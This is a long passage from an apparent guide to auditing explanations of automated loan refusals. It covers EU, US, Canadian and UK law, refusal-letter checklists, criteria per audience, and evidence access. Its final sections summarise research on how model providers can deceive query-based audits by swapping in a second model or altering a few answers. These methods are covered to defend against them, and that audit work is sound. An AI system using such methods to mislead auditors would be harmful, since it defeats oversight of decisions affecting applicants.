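Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the decision, so it covers cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does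 not already provide the same right.

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union amended the Act because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses with the December 2027 date.

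The amendment did not change the date for Article 86, so on paper the right has applied since August. It is doubtful that anyone can use it yet, because the European Union postponed Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, along with the rest of that part of the Act. One could reply that Article 86 defines the systems it covers by reference to Annex III itself, and that legislators who changed so many dates would have changed this one if they had wanted to.

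The other reason, which is harder to answer, is that under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Deployers are operators, and every credit model in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, this would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for now, and would exempt an unchanged model even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The explanatory text for this exemption is mostly about providers that go on selling an existing product, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly.

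An auditor working now should therefore base any adverse legal finding against a lender on the GDPR or consumer credit law, not on Article 86 alone. The auditor should still record whether the lender could answer a request under Article 86.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The three-line rule in the invented example is therefore probably not an AI system if the lender's staff wrote it by hand, but it may well be one if software derived it from past loans. The GDPR does not make this distinction, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

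### New rights for borrowers

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have to apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to a refused borrower than Article 86. Under Article 18(8), whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. These rights apply even if the automated processing is not the only basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve each result.

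The directive doesn't cover mortgages, and it generally covers loans only up to 100,000 euros. It takes effect through national legislation, so the auditor needs the wording that the relevant country adopted.

| Provision | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | Who receives it | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to use the data | The person concerned, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
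| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | The provider | The deployer | How to interpret the output, with accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | The provider, through the system's design | The people who oversee it | What they need to interpret, overrule or stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
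| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision that draws on an Annex III system and has significant effects | The deployer | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The lender | The consumer, on request | The logic, the risks and the effect on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |

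All three rights for affected people depend on a request. A refusal letter can therefore be lawful without containing the full explanation, as long as the lender gives one when the applicant asks. Under Article 18(9) of the directive, the lender has to tell her in the letter, without delay, that it refused her and, where relevant, that the assessment was automated, that she can have a human assess it, and how to contest the result. The auditor should check both the letter and how the lender responds to a reply. A good way to check the response is to send a request from a test account and see what comes back within the month that the GDPR normally allows.

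The GDPR itself may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword several of its provisions, including Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the other institutions come next. Until those talks finish, the present text and both court rulings stand. An auditor should note which version of the law was in force on the date of each decision.

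### Outside the European Union

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the lender must give only reasons it actually considered and may not leave out a principal one, and it advises against giving more than four.

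These notices are more specific than much of what European companies send, but in one respect they can contain less than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires. The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether she had lived there too long or not long enough. "Savings" might pass in the same way, and she wouldn't learn that she was only 500 euros short.

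The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender with a points system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant got 12 points for savings and 20 for income. If people who barely passed averaged 20 and 24, the first method would make savings her weakest factor, at 8 points below average compared with 4 for income. If all applicants averaged 22 and 34, the second method would make income her weakest factor, at 14 points below average compared with 10 for savings. Both explanations would be lawful and true, but they would lead her to work on different things. An auditor should ask which method the lender uses, and should object if it switches between them from case to case.

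The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must give reasons as specific as any other lender's. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of its guidance documents. This changes little for lenders, because the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from guidance. Only Congress can remove it from the statute.

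State law is less settled. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far the system contributed to it, what data the system used, and the source of that data. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Checklists written for the 2024 law are still in circulation, so an auditor should check that the deployer is not relying on one.

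California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. If a consumer asks, a business will have to explain the logic so that she can understand how the system processed her information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. This is close to the European court's wording. But the rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, and businesses may withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a court. California's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute, which leaves much of a bank's loan data outside the rules even though they list lending.

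Canada's federal financial supervisor has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers the models, including AI models, used by banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. It treats difficulty in explaining a model as part of the risk that the institution has to manage, with more scrutiny for riskier models. Under the guideline, the institution answers to its own management and to the supervisor, and a refused customer has no right to an explanation. Quebec's privacy law does give the customer that right when a business makes a decision by automated processing alone. The customer can ask what personal information the business used and what the reasons and principal factors for the decision were, and can put their case to an employee who is able to review it.

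A bank could comply fully with the Canadian guideline and still send customers useless letters, or send excellent letters about a model that its own risk managers don't understand. Auditors should keep their findings on the bank's internal understanding separate from their findings on the letters, and a deployer shouldn't offer its model-risk file as proof that customers receive an explanation.

### How well explanation methods fit the law

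A lender with an opaque model will probably turn to a standard explanation method to meet these duties. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) worked out which properties an explanation needs under three areas of European and German law: the GDPR, product safety and liability, and the duties of people who manage a company on others' behalf and have to check whether an AI system's advice is plausible. Each area called for different properties. They concluded that current methods do not fully satisfy any of these demands and are weakest on correctness, meaning agreement with the model, and on estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation.

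The weakness on correctness is serious after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a lender that passes on a wrong explanation has not described what it actually applied. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis without measurements, so an auditor can't use it to fail a particular lender, but it does give the auditor a reason to reject "we use SHAP" as an answer.

The ruling of the Court of Justice of the EU probably doesn't outlaw opaque models. On a strict view, nobody can describe the principles that a large neural network applied, because nobody knows them. But the court seems to have required less than this. It accepted an account of which data the company used and how changes in them would have altered the result, and a lender can establish both by running the model again with different inputs. The lender is still responsible for getting these statements right, which is much easier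 with a readable rule.

Feature attribution on its own looks like a poor fit, because it doesn't show the applicant what change would have led to a different result. Lawyers may also expect reasons that justify a decision rather than only describe how it was made.

### A checklist for the refusal letter

The checklist below assumes that software alone refused a consumer loan in the EU and that the new directive covers the loan. Some items belong in the refusal letter, while the lender may give others only on request. A lender that puts everything in the letter will save itself work and make the auditor's job easier.

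| What the auditor checks | Legal source | Where it must appear |
|---|---|---|
| The lender states without delay that it has refused the loan | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | Letter |
| It states that software assessed the application | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | Letter |
| It explains how to get a human assessment and contest the refusal | GDPR, Article 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) and (9) | Letter |
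| It names the personal data that the system used | GDPR, Article 15; Dun & Bradstreet | Reply, preferably also the letter |
| It gives the grounds that actually produced the result, and a rerun of the file confirms them | Dun & Bradstreet | Reply, preferably also the letter |
| It states what change would have led to approval | Dun & Bradstreet, as one acceptable method | Reply, preferably also the letter |
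| If a bought-in score played a determining role, the agency that calculated it can explain it | SCHUFA | Agency's reply; the letter should name the agency |
| The wording is short and plain, and doesn't consist of a formula or a bare score | GDPR, Article 12(1); Dun & Bradstreet | Both |
| If the lender withheld anything as a trade secret, an authority or court has received it | Dun & Bradstreet | The lender's records |

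The lender in the invented example wrote something like this:

> We refused your application because you missed a payment in the past year.

The sentence is short and plain enough, but it doesn't give the grounds that produced the result, because the system still refuses the application when rerun without the missed payment. It would also be deficient in the United States, because it omits the applicant's savings, which were a principal reason for the refusal.

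An adequate sentence is longer:

> Our software refused your loan application because you have savings of 9,500 euros and we require 10,000 euros. Without those savings, you needed both an income of at least 30,000 euros and no missed payments in the past year, but your income is 28,000 euros and you missed one payment. We would have approved the loan if you had savings of 10,000 euros and everything else had stayed the same.

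An auditor can confirm this by rerunning the application with different values. Raising only the savings to 10,000 euros should produce an approval, and so should raising the income to 30,000 euros and removing the missed payment together. Raising the income alone or removing the missed payment alone should not. The applicant can also check the sentence against her own papers. If the lender's software overlooked an account holding another 900 euros, the adequate sentence gives her the figure she needs to notice the omission, while the deficient one would lead her to dispute a late payment.

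## Turning each audience's questions into audit criteria

The adequate refusal letter would give the applicant the information she needs, but it would not help a loan officer decide when to overrule the system or show a manager how often the system is wrong. The law sets few requirements for explanations to loan officers and managers, so the auditor has to write the criteria. "Users understand the decision" is a common aim, but it doesn't work as a criterion because it doesn't specify which users, what they should understand, or how to tell whether they do.

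### Audiences and their questions

A loan system has at least six audiences: the applicant, the loan officer who operates it, the manager who chose it, its developers, the regulator, and an expert who examines it for a court. Most of what they want to know fits a few standard questions. Researchers at IBM compiled a bank of these in 2020 for interviews with 20 of the company's designers, and Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, built on it. For the invented refusal, the questions and their answers are:

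- How does the system work? It applies the lender's rule, which approves people with enough savings, or with enough income and a clean record.
- How well does it work? The lender knows how many of its borrowers repaid, but not how many of the people it refused would have.
- Why did it refuse her? Her savings were too low, and she met neither condition of the other route.
- Why did it not approve her, when it approved a neighbour who had also missed a payment? The neighbour had savings of 12,000 euros.
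- What if her income rose to 30,000 euros? The system would still refuse her, because of the missed payment.
- What would get her the loan? Another 500 euros in savings, or the higher income together with a clean record.
- What would leave the result unchanged? Clearing the missed payment alone, or raising her income alone.

Explanations seldom answer the last question. With that answer, the applicant would not have waited for the missed payment to lapse and then reapplied in vain.

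The applicant mainly needs to know why the system refused her and what would change the result. A loan officer also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, and a manager needs error rates across all applicants. Developers have to predict how the system will respond to untested inputs. A regulator asks how the lender treats applicants in general, while a court's expert has to establish what happened to a particular applicant.

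Job titles don't reliably predict what people need explained. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed, bought, evaluated or used AI systems. Nearly all had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained. Some had to explain the system to others, which takes more understanding than using it. Only three said outright that they wanted to know how the AI worked, and several said they didn't care. Many preferred to try the system with different inputs or talk to an engineer they trusted, and they wanted to know how it fails as much as how it works.

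Everyone in this small sample had a postgraduate degree and professional experience with AI, so a lender can't cite their indifference to justify sending applicants a letter with little explanation. The finding about roles is still useful. A loan officer who also trains new colleagues and sits on the committee that buys software belongs to three audiences, so the auditor should apply the criteria for all three in her case.

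*Beyond expertise and roles*, a 2021 conference paper, separates what people know from what they need, and divides their knowledge into formal, instrumental and personal. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but know her own finances better than the lender does. If she is a statistician, the lender can word its explanation differently, but she still needs to know what would get her the loan.

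Some audiences will ask for answers that the deployer has a reason to withhold. Langer and colleagues give the example of a candidate who learns why she scored badly on a personnel test and can then game it. A lender might object that applicants who know the savings limit will borrow 500 euros for a day to meet it. The lender could prevent this by requiring the money to have been in the account for three months. The auditor should therefore ask whether the lender has considered such a remedy before accepting that the limit must stay secret.

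### What the existing instruments cover

Several organisations have published lists, levels or principles that an auditor can borrow from. These differ most in whether they cover the truth of an explanation.

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a self-assessment tool that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020. Winikoff and colleagues quote its two questions on explanation: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users on whether they understand them. The lender could answer yes to both, because it sent a letter, and customers who wrongly believe they were refused the loan over a missed payment will say in a survey that they understand the decision.

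IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, has a scale for end users:

| Level | What the end user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" in specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

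These levels describe the kind of answer a system gives, so one that gives false reasons can still reach level 3. The standard has separate requirements for bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A refused applicant doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, the end users are the doctors.

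*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does cover truth. Under its principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, which should correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The original refusal letter would fail on correctness. The principle about operating conditions is also useful for loans, because a rule written for salaried applicants may work badly for a self-employed applicant with irregular income. The principles don't set a minimum for how accurate or understandable an explanation has to be.

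The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers more audiences, including data providers and "AI subjects", its term for affected persons. It also has headings for describing what an audience needs, such as expertise, completeness and depth. Its final draft defined two properties that an auditor can turn into measures. Behavioural accuracy is how closely the outcomes an explanation would lead someone to expect match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the system's output by applying the stated criteria in their heads. The auditor has to set the thresholds and rule out explanations that merely justify a decision.

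The British guidance, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, comes from the data protection regulator and the national institute for data science. One chapter, ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, lists six kinds of explanation:

- the reasons for the decision
- who is responsible for the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- what data went into the decision
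- what the organisation did to make the system fair
- what it did to make the system safe and accurate
- what it did to consider the effects on people and society

For each kind of explanation, the organisation can describe its general process or the outcome in a particular case. An auditor should check which of these it provides, because a lender could describe its data checks and staff training at length without telling the applicant why it refused her. The organisation also decides which kinds each audience needs, and the auditor should ask it to justify that choice.

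The guidance dates from 2020 and sets out good practice, but it is not a statutory code. It has been under review since the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) reports that new regulations, in force from 12 May 2026, require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. That code was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Until the code appears, the guidance is more useful as a list of topics than as a pass-or-fail standard.

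### The 2025 scoresheet, completed for the lender

Winikoff and colleagues designed their scoresheet because they found the existing standards too general. It has tick boxes and short answers, without numbers. Before filling it in, the assessor identifies the audiences, their goals and the risks, because they can't judge whether a description is adequate without knowing its purpose.

Suppose that the lender's staff wrote the loan rule by hand, and that an employee picks the reason for each refusal letter from a list. With refused applicants as the audience and the original letter as the explanation, the completed sheet looks like this:

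| Field | Options | Entry for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Source code available | Tick | Ticked: the auditor has the rule |
| Training data available | Yes, no, not applicable | Not applicable |
| Access to developers | Tick | Ticked: the employees who wrote the rule |
| Access to trusted experts in the field | Tick | Ticked: experienced loan officers |
| Reliability of explanations | Low, high, not applicable | Low |
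| Steps taken to ensure reliability | Free text | None: nobody compares the letters with the rule |
| Information on how the system works | Tick | Blank: applicants receive none |
| Information on how well it works | Tick | Blank |
| Features of individual explanations | Customised, interactive, state their confidence, state how far they generalise | Blank |
| Concepts used | Examples, features, beliefs, events, goals, actions, preferences, values, other | Features |
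| Questions about the past | Did it? Why? Why not? Why this rather than that? | Did it? Why? |
| Questions about the future | Will it? Why? Why not? Why this rather than that? | Blank |
| Hypothetical questions | What if? How to get a result? How to keep a result? | Blank |
| Automation | Full, partial, manual | Partial: an employee picks the reason |

The access fields need a note as well as a tick, because the developers may take weeks to reply or be reluctant to discuss a weakness in their own work.

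To fill in the reliability field, the assessor can ask the developers how the explanations are generated, or look for two cases with different results in which the explanation for one mentions only facts true of both. The applicant and her neighbour are such a pair. Both had missed a payment, so the letter's reason also applies to the neighbour, who got the loan. The lender could get a "high" by generating each letter directly from the rule or from a log of the conditions the applicant failed. If it used a separate model to produce explanations, it would have to show how it keeps that model consistent with the one that makes the decisions.

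The lower half of the sheet records only which questions the system can respond to, so "Why?" gets a tick even though the letter's answer is false. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend travel activities and explain its choices, it responded to a surprisingly wide range of questions. But they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on the explanations. An auditor should therefore read the reliability field before the ticks below it.

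A supplementary checklist helps auditors fill in the fields on how the system works and how well it performs. It covers the system's structure and process, its performance, risks and limitations, and the source and preparation of any training data. A limitation might be that a loan system is suitable only for salaried employees. Whether these fields deserve a tick depends on the audience. The lender's loan officers have a copy of the rule, so an auditor would tick "how the system works" for them and leave it blank for applicants. The scoresheet isn't divided by audience, because people move between roles. An auditor should still complete a separate copy for each audience, because a tick on a shared copy could hide the fact that applicants know nothing about how the system works.

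The adequate letter would improve several entries. It tells the applicant that she needed both a higher income and a clean record to get a different result, so she can work out that clearing the missed payment alone would not be enough. It could also state how far the explanation generalises, since savings of 10,000 euros are enough whatever an applicant's income or payment record. The confidence box would stay blank because a fixed rule produces no confidence level. Most of the listed concepts, such as beliefs and goals, are meant for robots and software agents.

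The sheet has no field for whether anyone understood the explanation. It is also largely untried. Only its authors have used it, on six systems, none of which decides who gets a loan, a job or a benefit.

### Requirements for self-explaining systems

Leue and colleagues give understanding more weight in their 2026 requirements for self-explaining systems, which produce explanations of themselves. Under the general requirement that a system be explainable, they list nine more specific ones. The system needs a means of producing explanations, and models of itself, its users and its surroundings from which to derive them. The presentation and content have to suit the target group, and the timing and scope should be adjustable. An explanation must be correct and contribute to understanding, and it is good only if it is correct and measurably helps a member of the target group. They include these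 two conditions in their definition of an explanation, so the lender's original letter would not qualify as one.

Correctness is a very demanding criterion, because the explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. The lender can meet the requirement for the system, since its rule describes exactly what the system does. Nobody has a comparable readable description of a large neural network. A correct model of the context is even harder to achieve, as Leue and colleagues acknowledge, because it always simplifies. The lender can prove what its rule does with 9,500 euros in savings, but not that the applicant has no account elsewhere.

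They derived the requirements from earlier literature, checked them against two imagined traffic scenarios, and present them as a high-level, incomplete set without measures or thresholds. But their definition specifies a target group, a thing to be explained, a context and a goal, and filling in those four items gives an auditor part of a criterion.

### From a vague aim to a criterion

A usable criterion names an audience, a task, a measure and a threshold. The task matters most, because people can sincerely believe that they understand something when they don't. To turn "users understand the decision" into a criterion for the refusal letter, the auditor could proceed as follows:

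1. Replace "users" with refused applicants, including people who read slowly or in a second language.
2. Decide what they need the explanation for. Here it is to work out whether and how they could get the loan.
3. Choose a task that only someone who understood the letter could do reliably. Participants read the applicant's letter and say whether each of four changes would have led to approval: savings of 10,000 euros, a clean record alone, an income of 30,000 euros alone, and that income with a clean record.
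4. Choose a measure, such as the share of participants who get all four answers right. Someone guessing yes or no each time would manage this once in 16 attempts, or about 6% of the time.
5. Set a threshold, for example 80%, and the number of participants.

The correct answers are yes, no, no and yes. A participant who believed the original letter would probably say that a clean record alone was enough, so the task would reveal a misunderstanding that a satisfaction survey would miss.

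The aim also has to be something an explanation can achieve. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a property, such as fairness, and a person being able to assess whether it has that property. A clear letter can help an applicant notice that a rule is unfair, but it doesn't make the rule fair. "A refused applicant can tell which rule the lender applied to her" is therefore a criterion for an explainability audit, while "the system treats applicants fairly" belongs in a different audit.

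The table gives an example for each audience. The numbers are illustrative.

| Audience | Task | Measure and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Say which of four changes would have led to approval | At least 80% get all four right |
| Loan officer | Review ten refusals, two of which rest on planted data errors | At least 90% of officers find both |
| Manager | State the system's known error rates and what the lender doesn't know | Every manager who approved the system mentions that it has no repayment data on refused applicants |
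| Developer | Predict the results for 20 new files after a change to the savings limit | All 20 correct |
| Regulator | Establish the grounds for 50 refusals from the lender's records | All 50, without help from the lender's staff |
| Court's expert | Reproduce one refusal with the version of the rule in force that day | Same result, with every step documented |

Participants can correctly follow a letter that misdescribes the model, so the auditor needs a separate criterion for whether the letters are true. For the lender, the auditor could take a sample of 200 letters, rerun each file with each change that the letter says would have led to approval, and check that it does. The auditor should accept no failures, because the rule is so short.

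### Who should set the threshold

The organisation that commissions the audit should usually choose the threshold, after hearing from the people who would live with the errors or their representatives, such as a debt advice charity. A lender shouldn't choose it alone, because the lender pays for better explanations while applicants bear the consequences of bad ones. The auditor has no special authority to decide how much misunderstanding applicants should put up with. Where a regulator has set a minimum, the threshold must be at least that high.

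Converting percentages into numbers of people helps in setting a threshold. If the lender refuses 5,000 applicants a year and 80% understand why, 1,000 people a year misunderstand the reason. At 95%, 250 would. The people setting the threshold can then discuss whether preventing 750 misunderstandings a year justifies rewriting the letter. If they can't agree on a number, they can require the new letter to do clearly better than the old one in the same test, although it might still be poor.

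The lender often commissions the audit. When it does, the auditor should publish the threshold, who proposed it and why, so that readers can judge whether it was lenient. The auditor should also reject a threshold that people could meet by guessing. Everyone involved has to agree on the threshold before the tests begin, because a lender that knows it scored 72% is likely to argue for a threshold of 70%.

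### Whether to give a single score

A buyer comparing ten loan systems will want a single score for each, which is also easier to put in a contract or board report. Winikoff and colleagues mention an earlier scorecard that rates systems from 1 to 7.

Averaging the scores lets strengths cancel out a fatal weakness. Suppose the lender's original letter also explained how to contest the refusal, and an auditor scored it out of ten on each of speed, brevity, plain wording, instructions for contesting, and truth. With zero for truth and full marks for everything else, the letter would score 40 out of 50, or 80%, even though it gave the applicant a false reason.

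A combined score depends on weights that nobody can derive from the evidence. Suppose one system scores 90 for truth and 60 for clarity, and another scores 70 and 85. If both criteria count equally, the second system ranks higher, with 77.5 to the first's 75. If truth counts twice as much as clarity, the first ranks higher, with 80 to 75. Averaging across audiences causes a similar problem, because loan officers' good understanding would offset applicants' confusion in the score.

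A single score for the whole system is therefore hard to defend. A percentage for one criterion is fine, because it is clear what it measures. Certification needs an overall result, which the certifier can get by designating some criteria as essential and requiring the system to pass all of them. A board can track progress by counting the essential criteria the system still fails, as long as the auditor also names them.

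## Obtaining enough access and evidence

To apply criteria like these, an auditor has to rerun applicants' files through the model, read the loan rule and see the letters that applicants received. A lender may refuse some of this access because its supplier treats the model as a trade secret or because the files contain personal data. The auditor should work out which evidence each criterion needs and agree with the lender on access to it before the tests begin.

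### What to ask for

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as instructions, letter templates and internal test results | What the organisation intended and what it already knew | Whether the system in use matches them |
| Decision records, with the letters | What the lender told people, and whether it approved others to whom the stated reason also applied | What a different input would have produced |
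| Queries | Whether a stated change would have altered the result | How the model reached the result |
| Scores | How close a case came to the cut-off | Why the score was what it was |
| Model internals | How the model calculated a result | What happened before and after the model ran |
| Training data and procedure | Where an odd pattern may have come from | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff interviews | Who writes the letters, and from what information | Whether the staff are right |

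An auditor who can only send queries has black-box access. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of what happens inside the model, such as its scores, and with white-box access can inspect all of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the findings of internal tests. This kind matters most for the invented lender, where an employee picks the reason for each letter from a list. An auditor who had the complete model but never saw the letters or spoke to that employee would miss the fault.

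Only the trained model can show an auditor how the system treats a particular applicant. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that developers can derive many different models from the same training data, and that these may differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else. Many different models can also come from the same training procedure, or from the same skeleton, which is their term for a model's structure without the learned numbers. Both can still be useful to an auditor. The skeleton would show that separate software reads the payslips before the loan model runs, and the training procedure can reveal a questionable choice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's own researchers later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately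 likely to contain misinformation.

Organisations often remove or blur details in decision records to protect people's privacy before sharing them with auditors. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor had to estimate how differently each model treated demographic groups, using summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Although this is one of the simplest audit tasks, they found that common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the errors in these estimates.

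They didn't test explanations, but these are probably even more sensitive, since a letter may depend on one exact figure. If the lender rounded savings to the nearest thousand euros, the refused applicant's 9,500 would become 10,000, and rerunning her file would produce an approval. The auditor should ask for exact values in every field the model uses, and let the lender replace names and addresses with codes.

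### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Queries produce evidence about the specific model that people will face, and they let the auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet. The auditor can repeat the same test after the developer rebuilds the model, and the provider doesn't have to disclose its code or data. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures stay hidden, and they can't study a system's components separately if they see only the final output. Casper and colleagues also consider explanations produced from queries alone unreliable, because many methods fail to identify which inputs caused the output, and a provider can manipulate some methods to make a harmful decision look harmless.

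Like Casper and colleagues, Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and say that it may not reveal a mistake in a specific case, the developers' intentions, or what a harmed person needs to obtain redress. The two groups disagree about how often auditors need more access. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a standard audit to every system's details. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access whenever an audit is meant to be rigorous.

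The access needed to check an explanation depends on what the organisation claims. A few reruns are enough to check the adequate refusal letter. The criticism of black-box methods doesn't apply here, because each rerun directly tests one stated change. But if the lender said that its neural network "weighs long-term financial stability", no practical number of queries could confirm that the network contains anything of the kind.

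Auditing by query assumes that the answers come from the model that makes the decisions. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong, although they list manipulation among the problems for future work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much an auditor can learn from queries that are answered with explanations. If the provider is honest, the auditor may learn a great deal. For some models, which add up weighted inputs, a single counterfactual (the nearest case with a different result) can show whether an input such as sex has any influence, because the counterfactual differs from the original case only in the inputs that carry weight. But if the provider answers every query from a model other than the one that makes the decisions, the auditor cannot detect it. Yadav and colleagues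 suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

A provider may not need a second model to deceive an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an auditor who sends 400 queries, half from each of two groups, to compare approval rates. The provider could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The auditor can include some queries whose true answers they already know, but this is a weak defence against such a small change. If 20 of the 400 queries were checks of this kind and the provider altered two answers at random, the auditor would catch it only about one time in ten. The paper therefore proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the audit's queries.

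An auditor of refusal letters can also collect some directly from past applicants, submit those applicants' files through the lender's test system, and compare the results with the original letters. A mismatch may only mean that the lender has since updated its model, so the auditor needs to know which version was running when each letter was sent.

### Decisions and explanations without queries

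Sometimes an auditor can't submit queries. A consumer group, for example, may have only the decisions and explanations its members have shared. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much such a group could verify.

They treat a local explanation as a region of cases around the person's own, together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model throughout that region. For the refused applicant, the region could be everyone with savings of 9,000 to 9,999 euros and an income below 30,000 euros, and the rule would be "refuse". LIME explanations have roughly this form, with a weighted sum of the inputs as the rule. So do those from Anchors, a method that looks for ranges of values within which the model almost always gives the same result. Three quantities then matter:

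- **Local loss** is the share of cases in the region for which the simple rule and the model disagree. In the applicant's example it is zero.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss at or above a limit the auditor chooses, such as 10%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg preferred this to an average, which could be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones.
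- **Locality** is the share of all cases that fall inside an explanation's region, measured for the explanation with the smallest region.

The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate the explainability loss from it. To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people whose cases fall in the same region. If a region holds one case in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 people to compare with. If it holds one in a million, then about 99% of the time the auditor would find nobody to compare with and couldn't tell whether the lender had invented the rule.

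Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turned this intuition into a lower and an upper bound on the number of cases. Let λ be the locality and ε the error that the auditor will tolerate. Up to constants and a small correction to the exponent, the lower bound is 1/(ελ). For any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which a smaller sample gives an estimate outside the tolerance at least a third of the time. This holds even if every explanation has the simple form "everyone in this range gets the same result".

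The upper bound comes from a method that works. The auditor splits the sample in two and checks the explanations in one half against the cases from the other half that fall in their regions. The number of cases needed is roughly

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where γ is the limit on local loss, ε₁ is the relative error allowed in applying that limit, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final estimate. Suppose γ and ε₁ are both 10% and ε₂ is 1%. If the smallest region holds one case in a hundred, the formula gives about a million cases, before constants and logarithmic factors. If it holds one in a million, the formula gives about ten billion. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so an explanation that covers half as many people takes about twice as many cases to check.

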